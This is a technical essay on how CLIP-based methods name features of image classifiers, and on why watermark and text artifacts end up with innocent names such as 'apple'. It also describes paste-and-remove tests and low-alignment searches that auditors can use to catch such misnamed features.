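CLIP can misread a phrase even when each of its words has a single meaning. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether CLIP connects an attribute with the right object. For an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, for example, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. On three sets of computer-generated scenes, it chose correctly in 56%, 51% and 50% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The score between an image and a text therefore depends on which words the text contains and hardly at all on how they are paired.

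CLIP's embeddings do contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read an object's attribute from the embedding of a two-object scene. The classifiers were right at least 95% of the time for images and 99% for texts. However, the two encoders store this information differently, so comparing an image vector with a text vector loses most of it.

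For the label "white border", this means the score may mostly reflect "white" and "border" separately. If a feature responds to white shoes, and every shoe photo in the collection has a black border, "white border" and "black border" could get almost the same score for it. A feature that detects white borders is less prone to this confusion, because its top-activating images share the white border but differ in what it surrounds, so averaging their vectors weakens the other colours. But "white border" may then fit both features well, and a reader can't tell from the name which kind of feature it is. The experiments used scenes with at least two objects, so they don't measure how often short phrase labels are wrong.

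Multiplying every text vector by a matrix trained on correct and swapped captions recovers much of the lost information without changing CLIP. Accuracy on new images from the three sets of scenes rose to between 94% and 97%. On a benchmark of real photos with swapped captions, it rose less, from 62% to 74%. One could apply such a matrix to a whole vocabulary before naming, but it slightly lowered accuracy on photos of single objects, which may resemble the average naming problem more closely than scenes of coloured shapes do.

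*When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) found that CLIP tends to choose the name of an object over the name of its colour when both are correct answers. A vocabulary that contains both "shoe" and "white" will therefore tend to favour "shoe". This preference may be partly because captions mention objects more often than attributes.

### Penalising words that fit everything

CLIP-Dissect corrects for word priors by comparing how well a word fits a feature's images with how well it fits the images of other features. It measures this with weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI).

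The calculation starts from the share p(t|x) that the softmax over the vocabulary gives word t on image x. Let B be the set of a feature's top-activating images. The probability that word t describes all of them is the product of its shares:

$$p(t\mid B)=\prod_{x\in B}p(t\mid x)$$

Choosing the word with the highest p(t|B) would favour generic words, which have a fairly large share on almost any image. Pointwise mutual information divides this probability by p(t), the probability that the word describes a random set of images. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and a weight λ controls how much to subtract:

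$$\text{WPMI}(t)=\log p(t\mid B)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

Since p(t) is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and subtracting it raises every score. Rare words gain the most, so generic words no longer score highest. Setting λ to 0 removes the correction, while setting it to 1 makes the score the full pointwise mutual information.

Oikarinen and Weng estimate p(t) from the network itself. They calculate p(t|B) for every neuron in the layer and take the average:

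$$p(t)\approx\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}p(t\mid B_j)$$

Here C is the set of neurons in the layer and B_j is the set of top-activating images of neuron j.

Take an invented layer with four features and two top-activating images for each. "Photo" has a share of 0.5 on every image, so its p(t|B) is 0.25 for every feature. "Dog" has a share of 0.4 on the two images of feature 1, which makes 0.16, and a share of 0.05 on all the others, which makes 0.0025. Averaging over the four features gives a p(t) of 0.25 for "photo" and 0.042 for "dog". The scores for feature 1 are:

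| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo | −1.39 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| dog | −1.83 | 0.07 | 1.34 |

Without the correction, feature 1 is named "photo". "Dog" scores highest once λ passes 0.25. At λ = 1, "photo" scores exactly 0 because it fits feature 1 no better than it fits any other feature.

### The soft version

WPMI needs a fixed number of top-activating images, and Oikarinen and Weng used 28. The right number probably differs between features. SoftWPMI instead gives each image a probability q of belonging to B. If the image belongs, it multiplies the word's score by p(t|x), and if it doesn't, it multiplies the score by 1. The expected factor is

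$$q\,p(t\mid x)+(1-q)=1+q\,\big(p(t\mid x)-1\big)$$

If each image belongs to B independently of the others, the expected value of p(t|B) is the product of these factors over all probe images. SoftWPMI uses this expected value in place of p(t|B) in both terms of the WPMI formula.

In the experiments, q falls linearly from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the 100th, and is 0 for the rest. Although these first 100 values are close, SoftWPMI depends mostly on the strongest images, with some evidence from the rest of the 100. The factor can't fall below 1 − q, which is 0.002 for the top image and 0.03 for the 100th, and in a long vocabulary most shares are much smaller than 0.03. Doubling a word's share from 0.0005 to 0.001 therefore raises its log score by 0.18 on the top image but by only 0.016 on the 100th. The lower limit also prevents a single unsuitable image from ruling out a good word.

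### How much of the gain comes from the penalty?

Oikarinen and Weng also tested two other rules when they compared cosine with SoftWPMI on ResNet-50's output neurons. The table shows how many neurons got their exact class name. The average also includes a fourth set of probe images, ImageNet and Broden combined.

| Rule | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet validation | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
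| Cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 10.4% |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 68.4% |
| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 61.2% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 76.8% |

Rank reorder reaches 89.8% without penalising generic words, so such a penalty may not account for most of the difference between 15.9% and 95.0%. Using only the top 5% of a neuron's images, rank reorder rearranges the neuron's activations to follow the order of the images' similarity to a word, then measures how much the list has changed. Like WPMI and SoftWPMI, it concentrates on images that strongly activate the neuron, which probably explains much of the improvement over cosine.

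Rank reorder also corrects for a word's constant head start, because adding a constant to all of the word's similarities doesn't change the order of the images. The table therefore can't separate the benefit of removing word priors from the benefit of concentrating on the right images. Running SoftWPMI with λ = 0 would separate them, but the comparison doesn't include that run.

With the 20,000 common words as the vocabulary, Oikarinen and Weng measured how close each label came in meaning to the true class name. WPMI scored 0.53 and rank reorder 0.49 on ImageNet validation images, and WPMI was also ahead with the other three sets of probe images. Rank reorder had done better every time with class names as the vocabulary. Common words vary more in how general they are than class names do, so WPMI's penalty on generic words should matter more among them. The reversal fits that, but it could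 have other causes, since the two rules differ in several ways.

The settings for WPMI, including λ = 0.6, were the ones that worked best on ResNet-50's final-layer neurons, which were also used in the test. WPMI may be somewhat less accurate on neurons that weren't used for tuning.

### When many features share a concept

Because p(t) comes from the other features in the layer, the penalty applies to any word that fits many of them, whether the word is generic or describes something the network often detects.

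Suppose that the images of feature 1 in the invented layer also show leashes, and that "leash" has a share of 0.3 on both of them and 0.05 on all the other images. At λ = 1, "leash" scores 1.31, just below the 1.34 for "dog". If features 2 and 3 also responded to dogs, with the same share of 0.4 for "dog" on their images, the average p(t) for "dog" would rise from 0.042 to 0.121, and its score for feature 1 would fall to 0.28. Feature 1 would then be called "leash", even though nothing about it had changed.

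A limiting case shows how strong this effect can be. If n of N features fit a word equally well and the word has a probability of almost zero for the rest, then at λ = 1 its score for each of the n features is

$$\log\frac{N}{n}$$

The score no longer depends on how well the word fits. In a layer of 2,048 features, a word shared by 146 of them would score 2.6, and a word that fits only one would score 7.6. Real scores are less extreme, because other words also have some probability for every feature and SoftWPMI's lower limits narrow the differences. But SoftWPMI still applies the full penalty, because it uses λ = 1.

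The estimate also makes a feature's name depend on which other features are named with it. If an auditor runs SoftWPMI on a single neuron, p(t) equals that neuron's own p(t|B), so every word scores 0. If an auditor names 50 neurons chosen because they respond to similar things, the estimate would penalise the words that describe them.

Oikarinen and Weng define p(t) as the probability that a word describes a random set of images, and approximate it efficiently using the layer's neurons. Using random sets of probe images instead would follow the definition more closely. It would penalise a word for being common in the images, but not for correctly naming many features.

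## Why can a watermark or border end up with an innocent name?

A feature that detects a seller's watermark can get the name "apple" for several reasons, each with a different remedy. The vocabulary may have no word for watermarks, in which case it needs more words. It may contain "watermark", but CLIP may not have learned to connect that word with faint lettering across a photo, which calls for a better labelling model. Or the watermark may appear mostly on pictures of apples, so that "apple" does describe the images. In that case, different probe images are needed.

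### Watermarks in ImageNet

Many training photos in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or someone to contact there. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) showed that classifiers use this watermark to recognise cartons. The validation photos of cartons don't have it, and ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% over all classes. Li and colleagues then added a similar transparent watermark to every validation photo. ResNet-50 now recognised 88% of the cartons, but its overall accuracy fell to 49.4%. The added characters spelled the Chinese word for "shortcut", so the network must have been responding to the look of the characters and not to a factory's name.

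Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found a similar problem with "granny smith", the class for a green apple. Their program creates a counterfactual by altering a photo, within a fixed limit, to make a classifier as confident as possible that it shows a chosen class. The classifier must be trained to resist deliberately misleading changes, because the changes that raise an ordinary classifier's confidence look meaningless. Text-like marks kept appearing in the counterfactuals for "granny smith". The researchers checked the class's 1,300 training photos and found watermarks on 90 of them, 53 from the photo agency iStockphoto.

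They then pasted an imitation iStockphoto watermark on the test photos. In the table, precision is the share of photos classified as granny smith that really show one, and recall is the share of granny smith photos that the classifier recognises.

| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Granny smith precision | Granny smith recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
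| ResNet-50, robust version | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

The fall in precision probably involves few photos. The percentages fit a test set with 30 granny smiths, in which case ResNet-50 mistook three other photos for granny smiths before the change and 22 afterwards. If the other classes were about as large, those 22 mistakes came from nearly 30,000 photos. The watermark therefore moves some photos into the class, but it is seldom enough on its own. Most of the loss in overall accuracy has a different cause. Boreiko and colleagues attribute it to the lines in the watermark, which resemble features of classes such as "bow", "safety pin" and "reel".

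Both studies tested a classifier's final answers, while naming methods label its individual neurons. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested the neurons. They pasted a string of seven random characters (Chinese, Latin, Hindi or digits) at a random place in each of 998 ImageNet photos. For every neuron they calculated the AUC, here the chance that a watermarked photo activates it more strongly than a clean one. A neuron whose activation is unaffected by watermarks has an AUC of 0.5.

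The researchers tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet. Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect on the output neurons, including those for "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 output neurons were sensitive. Several networks, including ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161, had neurons in the last hidden layer that separated watermarked from clean photos almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.95 or below 0.05.

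Some of the hidden neurons that auditors want to name therefore detect watermarks. But Bykov and colleagues did not name these neurons with CLIP, so we can't tell from their study how many would get an innocent name.

### Searching the vocabulary for artifacts

A term missing from the word list is the easiest cause to check. The 20,000 common words that Oikarinen and Weng use and the class names of ImageNet-21k are both public text files. An auditor can search either list for "watermark", "border", "frame", "ruler" and "logo" before naming any features.

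A word list that contains one of these words may still lack a good name for the feature, because most of the words have other meanings. A border can separate two countries, a frame can be part of a bicycle, and a ruler can be a king. Captions probably use "border" at least as often for places as for the edge of a picture. Phrases such as "photo with a white border" and "photo with a watermark" are less ambiguous. If adding them to the list changes a feature's name to one of them, the feature was misnamed because the old list lacked a suitable entry.

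When the list has no suitable word, another takes its place, as "prague" did for "bridge". Bykov and colleagues' results suggest what the replacements might be if the vocabulary consists of ImageNet class names. The output neurons most sensitive to Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits belonged to classes that naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". An auditor could at least tell from either name that a feature has something to do with writing. But the classes most sensitive to Chinese watermarks were things like brooms and aprons, whose names would give an auditor no hint of writing.

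### Words that CLIP hardly connects with the pattern

A feature can also get the wrong name even when the right word is in the list. Oikarinen and Weng's worst example is a neuron in the first layer of a ResNet-152 that responds to white backgrounds. The method gave it a name that doesn't describe the background at all, although the list of the 20,000 most common English words almost certainly includes "white" and the method gave correct colour names to other neurons in the same layer.

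Oikarinen and Weng say that their method is not good at focusing on the background. It ignores where in the image a neuron was active. CLIP's preference for objects over colours probably makes this worse. The method would have the same difficulties with a neuron that responds to white borders, since a border is also a plain area around the subject of a photo.

They discuss this neuron together with the stripe detector named "zebra", but the two errors may have different causes. CLIP seems to link the word "stripes" to striped images fairly well, so the name "zebra" more likely comes from zebras in the top-activating images. The white-background neuron's name could come from either the objects in its images or a weak connection in CLIP between "white" and plain backgrounds.

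In the same network, the method correctly recognised that one neuron responds to text or labels, which the captioning method MILAN missed. CLIP can evidently connect some words with the sight of writing. However, a sign or label is often the subject of a photo, so the caption is likely to mention it, whereas people seldom mention a watermark when they caption a photo of an apple.

Captions rarely mention watermarks, but that doesn't by itself give "watermark" a low score, because ideal CLIP scores don't penalise rare words. Suppose one web photo in 20 has a watermark, and one in 10,000 of those photos has a caption that mentions it. If no other photo's caption uses the word, its ideal score on watermarked photos is log 20, or about 3.0. The score would be the same if one in ten of the watermarked photos had a caption that mentioned the watermark.

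Rare mentions cause two other problems. First, CLIP has few examples to learn from. At the invented rates above, 400 million training pairs contain 20 million watermarked photos, but only 2,000 of their captions mention the watermark. Second, captions that use the word in other ways can easily outnumber these. If another 38,000 captions use "watermark" for photos that aren't watermarked, such as pictures of banknotes or stationery, then only 5% of the captions with the word belong to watermarked photos. Since 5% of all photos are watermarked, the word carries no information about whether a photo is watermarked, and its ideal score on watermarked photos falls to 0.

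An auditor can measure this weakness without involving the feature at all. Take n clean photos, paste the same watermark W on each, and average the change in CLIP's image vector:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(E(x_i+W)-E(x_i)\big)$$

Here E is the image encoder and x_i + W is photo i with the watermark. The dot product of δ with a word's vector is the amount the watermark raises that word's score. The average image vector cancels out in the subtraction, so no word gains from being close to it. If "watermark" gains the most, CLIP has learned the word well enough. If "photo", "carton" or "newspaper" gains more, adding "watermark" to the list won't help, and the auditor needs a different labelling model or a better phrase.

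### Objects that go with the artifact

Even a well-learned word can lose if all the top-activating images show the same object. These invented scores, with the bonuses already removed, are for a feature that responds only to a watermark:

| Word | Top images show only apples | Top images show many different things |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| photo | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| watermark, learned well | 0.05 | 0.05 |
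| watermark, learned badly | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When every top image for a watermark feature shows an apple, the feature gets the name "apple", even if CLIP has learned "watermark" well and the word is in the list. With more varied images, the name is "watermark" if CLIP has learned the word and the list contains it, and "photo" otherwise. Testing the vocabulary on the apple images alone would therefore be misleading, because adding the missing word would not change the name.

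CLIP is right that the pictures in this case show apples. The error is concluding from this that the feature detects apples. The top-activating images can't justify that conclusion when they have more than one thing in common.

ImageNet has other pairings of this kind. Many training photos of white sharks show bars of the diver's protective cage. When Boreiko and colleagues altered a photo of a coral reef to make a classifier predict "tiger shark", a shark appeared from the left, but when the target was "white shark", only a grid appeared. If a hidden feature of such a classifier responds to cage bars, its top-activating images may well all include a shark, and nearest-word naming would then choose "shark" over "cage".

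How often this happens depends on the probe images. Bykov and colleagues started with 1,000 sample photos and removed two that already had Chinese watermarks. If the same share of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos has them, there are about 100, enough to make up all 100 images that SoftWPMI uses for each neuron. If those photos come from many classes, no single object fits them all, and a word for writing has a good chance of being chosen as the neuron's name. If most come from one class, the name of that class will probably be chosen. None of the validation photos of cartons has the watermark, so they can't be among the 100, although the training photos of cartons would be if the training set supplied the probe images.

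Cropping, which SemanticLens uses, should help with marks in a corner or around the edge, because the crop leaves out most of the object. It should help less with a watermark across the middle, since any crop that contains the lettering also contains the fruit or box underneath. Naming a feature from its decoder vector requires no probe images, but the name can still be wrong. If a mark and an object nearly always occur together in the autoencoder's training images, a single feature can represent both, and its decoder vector will then lean towards the object's name.

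### CLIP has learned watermarks too

CLIP's training images come from the web, where photos of cartons also have watermarks. Li and colleagues found many such photos in LAION, a public collection of web images that several versions of CLIP trained on. Three versions of CLIP, none trained on ImageNet's labels, recognised 12 to 16 percentage points more of the cartons in the validation set when the Chinese watermark was added to the photos.

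The naming method may therefore describe a watermark feature as "carton" even when the images show other things. The risk seems small for photos that look nothing like a carton. Averaged over all validation photos, the watermark raised the probability that CLIP gave to "carton" by at most 0.03 percentage points, compared with 7.56 points for ResNet-50.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied more directly how CLIP uses text in images. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the people watching. In machine learning, a Clever Hans effect is a correct answer based on the wrong evidence. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for this effect in models trained without class labels, and they include CLIP in that group. They used BiLRP, which breaks down the similarity a model computes for two images into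 contributions from pairs of places, one in each image.

CLIP's similarity score for two photos of garbage trucks came partly from a logo printed in the lower left corner of both. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which were trained on images without captions, relied on the trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that CLIP picks up text, faces and other identifying details because they help match a photo with its caption. They also trained a classifier on CLIP's image vectors to tell eight types of truck apart. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they added a logo to every image.

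PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, showed the same weakness on chest X-rays. It treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text-like annotations on the images. A classifier built on its vectors detected the disease with a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but its performance differed greatly between two sources of data. It classified every X-ray from one source correctly, all of them from people without COVID-19. On the other source, which included people with and without the disease, it raised a false alarm for 40% of those without it. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the classifier's reliance on the annotations.

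Because of the same tendency, a watermark or annotation shared by a feature's top-activating images probably contributes to the average vector used in nearest-word naming. It may move that vector towards what its text says rather than towards the more useful name "watermark", because the meaning of the text usually helps CLIP find the right caption more than the presence of a watermark does.

### When CLIP reads the watermark

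CLIP can read text in images to some extent. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which CLIP labels a photo of a cat as a goose when the word "Goose" is written over it. Researchers call this kind of manipulation a typographic attack.

A watermark could have the same effect on a feature's name without anyone intending it. Suppose a shop stamps "Alpine" on all its product photos, and a classifier has a neuron that detects the stamp. The neuron's top-activating images show shoes, lamps and chairs. These have little in common, so the average of their CLIP vectors mainly reflects the stamp. If CLIP recognizes the text, the nearest word may be "alps" or "mountain", and an auditor would think the neuron detects scenery in the background.

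The neuron in this example responds to the look of the lettering, not its meaning. An ordinary classifier learns only from class labels, and in Bykov and colleagues' tests, random strings of characters were enough to activate the sensitive neurons. The meaning of the words matters only when CLIP chooses the name. Replacing the stamp with different words in the same style would show this. If the neuron's activation stays the same while the name changes from "mountain" to, say, "river", then the name describes the text CLIP recognized rather than what the neuron detects.

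How often this happens is unknown. Typographic attacks use easily readable lettering, but many watermarks are faint or small. The word CLIP reads must also be in the vocabulary or close to a word that is, so a name like "iStockphoto" may end up as "photo" or "stock".

Liu and colleagues traced CLIP's ability to read text in images to particular attention heads, the parts of its image encoder that collect information from different patches of an image. They used a variant of a sparse autoencoder to split each head's output into features. In some heads, most features responded to things that look alike, such as Siamese cats. In others, most features responded to lettering, and the images that activated each one had little else in common. One such feature grouped pictures containing words like "Tamron" and "Tabor".

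The researchers then made the lettering heads ignore the image patches. Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of images with misleading text, this improved accuracy by up to 46.9%. It reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%.

Naming features with the modified CLIP should prevent names like "mountain" for the stamp, but it would also hide evidence that the images contain a stamp. The name might then come from whatever object is most common in those images. It may be more informative to name the features twice, with and without the modification, and look at those whose names change. Nobody seems to have tried this on artifact features.

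### An audit that lets the watermark through

We can use the granny smith class to follow one feature through a whole audit. The audit is hypothetical, but the numbers about the photos are real.

Suppose an auditor probes a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with its training photos, and one hidden neuron responds only to the iStockphoto watermark. Boreiko and colleagues saw watermarks in several classes, but a large share of this one seemed to occur only in "granny smith". The neuron's ten top-activating images are therefore all green apples with the watermark, and the naming method returns "apple".

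The auditor next checks what the neuron does and finds that it raises the score for "granny smith", as an apple detector would. A reviewer then looks at the ten images and agrees that "apple" describes them, so the feature passes. The name's recall is indeed 100%, but its precision is at most about 4%, because the neuron is active on only 53 of the 1,300 granny smith photos. Later, someone runs the classifier on a stock photo of a bell pepper. In Boreiko and colleagues' example, adding the watermark to such a photo made their robust classifier predict "granny smith" with a confidence of 0.65.

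The evidence for the steps in this story is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Granny smith training photos contain iStockphoto watermarks | Counted by Boreiko and colleagues |
| The watermark makes classifiers predict "granny smith" more often | Shown by pasting it on test photos |
| Single hidden neurons detect watermarks | Shown by Bykov and colleagues for Chinese characters, not for this watermark |
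| The top-activating images of such a neuron are all apples | Inferred from the make-up of the class |
| CLIP names the neuron "apple" | Inferred from cases such as "zebra" for stripes |
| A reviewer accepts the name | Inferred from the question that reviewers answer |

The inferred steps could fail in practice. The classifier might spread its response to the watermark over many neurons, so that no single neuron's top images are all watermarked apples. The top images could also include a few iStockphoto pictures of other things and make a reviewer suspicious.

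An attentive reviewer might notice the problem because the neuron's ten top images all have watermarks. Of the 1,300 photos, 90 have one, or about 7%. If the neuron responded to apples regardless of watermarks, the chance of all ten having one would be roughly 1 in 400 billion. But this calculation assumes that watermarked photos are otherwise like the rest. Many may be stock photos, which often show a single object in good light on a plain background, and such images might activate a real apple detector most strongly. The watermarks are a good reason to test the neuron, but they don't prove that it detects watermarks.

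### Pasting the watermark and taking it away

The way to find out is to change the watermark while leaving everything else in the photo as it is. The auditor pastes it on unrelated photos, removes it from the apples, and records the neuron's activation each time. These invented activations show what different kinds of neuron would do:

| The neuron detects | Clean apples | Watermarked apples | Clean other photos | Watermarked other photos |
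|---|---|---|---|---|
| apples | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| watermarks | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| only apples with a watermark | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

All three neurons are equally active on watermarked apples, so they could have the same top-activating images and the same name. Pasting the watermark on other photos identifies the watermark detector, whose activation rises from 0.1 to 2.0. This hardly affects the neuron that activates strongly only when the fruit and the watermark appear together, so an auditor might mistake it for an apple detector. Removing the watermark from apples corrects that mistake, because the neuron's activation falls from 2.0 to 0.2.

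Researchers have carried out both halves of this test, though not together and not on features named with CLIP. Bykov and colleagues did the pasting. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) gives an example of the removal half, using a classifier for horses and zebras. To set up the shortcut, the researchers added watermarks to 10% of the training photos of horses, imitating PASCAL VOC 2007, an older photo collection in which 15–20% of the horse pictures have one. For one watermarked horse, changing only the part of the image with the watermark switched the prediction to "zebra".

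Removing a watermark cleanly is harder than pasting one on. A program has to fill in the pixels under the lettering, and a blurred patch may itself affect the neuron. Filling in a patch of the same size elsewhere in the photo shows how large that effect is. Pasting an imitation watermark on some of the 1,210 granny smith photos that don't have one avoids the problem. It also compares apples with and without a watermark, provided the imitation is close enough to the original.

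Artifacts can also occur together. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), carton photos often have a web domain or a timestamp in the bottom right corner as well as the Chinese characters in the middle. If an auditor removes only the characters and the activation stays high, the neuron may be responding to the timestamp rather than the carton.

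The pasted mark has to resemble the real watermark. Chinese and Latin characters had very different effects in Bykov and colleagues' tests, so a neuron that ignores random Latin letters could still respond to the iStockphoto watermark. But any overlay can change activations for reasons unrelated to watermarks, as the confusion with bows and safety pins shows. A useful control is an overlay of the same size, position and transparency but with scrambled shapes. A watermark detector should respond much more to the real mark than to the scrambled one.

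The pasting test doesn't depend on names, so an auditor can run it on a whole layer. Bykov and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last hidden layer of DenseNet-161 by their sensitivity to Chinese characters. They then retrained the output layer on Caltech-256, another photo collection, leaving out the most sensitive neurons. Omitting 0.5% of the neurons made the new classifier much less dependent on the characters, and omitting up to 10% had no significant effect on its accuracy. This approach works only for artifacts that the auditor already suspects, because the auditor has to choose what to paste.

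## Can a poor match expose a feature that has no word?

A low alignment score might reveal artifacts that nobody has thought to paste. If the vocabulary has no good word for a feature, even the best word should fit poorly. An auditor could therefore set a cutoff and inspect by hand every feature that scores below it.

### A cutoff based on human ratings

Oikarinen and Weng set such a cutoff using their ratings of 500 random neurons, whose labels averaged 0.655 out of 1. They chose the lowest value above which the neurons' labels averaged at least 0.75, which was 0.16 for SoftWPMI. By that standard, 69.7% of the neurons in their ResNet-18 and 77.8% of those in their ResNet-50 are interpretable. They conclude that the remaining 20–30% have no simple explanation.

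The ratings don't support such a firm conclusion. Neurons at or below the cutoff still had an average rating of 0.53, so the evaluators accepted many of their labels. If 22.2% of a layer of 2,048 neurons fell below the cutoff, an auditor would have about 455 neurons to check, and many of them would have acceptable names.

Oikarinen and Weng chose the cutoff to produce the average of 0.75 above it, so that average is not evidence that the cutoff works. And the evaluators saw only top-activating images, so a cutoff tuned to their ratings counts the name "apple" for a watermark neuron as a success.

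The 0.16 cutoff is meaningful only within one layer and one vocabulary. SoftWPMI compares a word's fit to a neuron with its average fit across the layer on a logarithmic scale, so 0.16 corresponds to a ratio of e^0.16, or about 1.17. A label passes if it fits the neuron at least 17% better than it fits the average neuron, so a correct label that many neurons share can fall below the cutoff.

### High relevance and low alignment

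An auditor can save work by ignoring features that hardly affect the model's output. In *From What to How*, Dreyer and colleagues therefore combine alignment with relevance, an estimate of how much a feature contributes to a prediction.

Their top-k sparse autoencoders keep the k largest coefficients for each image (here 64 of 30,000) and set the others to zero. The autoencoders rebuild a vector from the last block of CLIP's image encoder, and the study covered four encoder sizes. A separate model, MobileCLIP-S2, scored each feature's top-activating images against the class names of ImageNet-21k.

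Let y be the cosine similarity between an image and a text. The relevance of feature j is the amount by which y would fall if the feature's coefficient a_j were zero. Calculating this exactly takes a separate run for every feature, so the researchers estimate it from the slope of y:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0}\;\approx\; a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

This is activation times gradient, and one backward pass through the last steps of the model gives it for all features at once. If we leave out a normalisation step between the rebuilt vector x and the output, it works out as

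$$R_j\approx\frac{a_j\|v_j\|}{\|x\|}\,\big(\cos(v_j,t)-y\cos(v_j,x)\big)$$

The fraction measures how much of the image vector comes from the feature. The bracketed term compares how well the feature itself matches the text with how well the image already matches it.

As an invented example, suppose the fraction is 0.3 for a watermark feature, y is 0.28 for the text "carton", and the feature's cosine with the image is 0.4. If the feature's cosine with "carton" is 0.20, its relevance is 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.4 × 0.28), or about 0.026, which is about 9% of the score. If its cosine with "carton" is 0.10, its relevance is about −0.004, so the feature slightly lowers the score even though its cosine with the word is positive.

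Dreyer and colleagues tested the estimate on 5,000 ImageNet photos by deleting the ten most relevant features one after another. The similarity fell faster than when they deleted features in order of activation or of cosine with the text alone.

Their rule then flags every feature that satisfies two conditions:

$$R_j\ge\tau_{\text{rel}}\quad\text{and}\quad s_j\le\tau_{\text{align}}$$

Here s_j is the feature's alignment score and the two values of τ are cutoffs that the user chooses.

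### What turned up among the low scores

In their search, the researchers selected features by activation instead of relevance. They kept the features whose coefficients averaged more than 3.0 over the 20 top-activating images, and looked at those that matched the class names poorly. Activation has the advantage of not depending on any particular text, but in the deletion tests, some of the most active features seemed to contribute nothing to the output or even to work against it. The search therefore found features that are strongly active and hard to name, but didn't show that each one affects predictions.

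In one of the larger encoders, ViT-L/14, 17,455 of the 30,000 features were active on at least 20 images. Dreyer and colleagues write that a substantial fraction of the strongly active ones had unexpected meanings, but give examples instead of a count. The examples include features for image captions, a watermark, the letter O or digit 0, car logos and electronics brands. Others respond to clip art, computer-game graphics or pairs of similar-looking objects.

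The low-scoring features include some for artifacts and visible text. The examples don't show what share of the low-scoring features these make up, or how many artifact features the search missed because they scored well.

### Searching without names

The study's counts come from a different search that doesn't use alignment scores. The "hundreds of surprising components" in the abstract include these cases too, so that number isn't a count of features with poor names.

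For each ImageNet class, the researchers calculated every feature's relevance on about 200 training photos of that class. This gave a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for each feature. They then took photos of other things that CLIP nevertheless scored highly for the class, and flagged a feature if its relevance R was unusually large:

$$z=\frac{R-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}>3$$

A manual review of the flagged features found 232 failure cases in ViT-B/16. Of these, 154 involved the ambiguous words and compound nouns described earlier, 57 spurious correlations, and 21 visible text.

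Better prompts helped with only some of these cases. Using full class names with templates raised the AUC for visible text by 0.117, with a standard error of 0.033. For spurious correlations, the AUC changed by −0.005, which is smaller than the standard error. The researchers suspect that a longer prompt reduces the influence of a few letters in the picture.

This kind of search can catch a watermark feature named "apple" because it doesn't use the name. The reviewer also sees the feature on photos outside the class, such as the stock photo of a bell pepper, where the watermark is easier to notice.

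However, it is likely to miss an artifact that is common in the class. Suppose a feature has relevance r on every photo with the artifact and 0 on every other photo, and a share p of the class's training photos has the artifact. The mean is then pr and the standard deviation is r√(p(1−p)), so on a photo with the artifact

$$z=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The z-score exceeds the threshold of 3 only if the artifact is on fewer than 10% of a class's photos. The iStockphoto watermark is on 53 of the 1,300 Granny Smith photos, or about 4%, which gives a z-score of 4.9. An artifact on 20% of a class's photos gives a z-score of 2 and isn't flagged, even though a model is more likely to learn it.

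### Comparing neurons with two lists

SemanticLens has the auditor write a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones for each class. A neuron's valid score is its highest alignment score with any valid concept, with the empty prompt subtracted as before, and its spurious score is its highest with any spurious one. Ideally, every neuron that matters for the class has a valid score above zero and a spurious score below zero. A spurious score above zero is a warning. If both scores are below zero, the neuron is "unexpected" and someone should look at its images.

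Dreyer and colleagues showed this on the ResNet-50 that recognises an ox partly by the cart. They labelled the neurons relevant to "ox" using a list of 56 terms for things like body parts, colours, breeds and landscapes. Three neurons in the last layer matched the terms no better than they matched an empty prompt. Looking at the images, the researchers found that one neuron responded to Indian people, one to palm trees and one to watermarks. The watermark neuron also mattered for "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". Bykov and colleagues had independently found that the output neurons for "safe" respond to Chinese watermarks.

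Here a poor match exposed an artifact that the list had no word for. The short list probably helped, because a list of 20,000 words is much more likely to contain one that beats the empty prompt by accident. A long vocabulary gives more precise names but fewer warnings. An auditor could use both, taking names from the long list and warnings from a short list of things the class should depend on.

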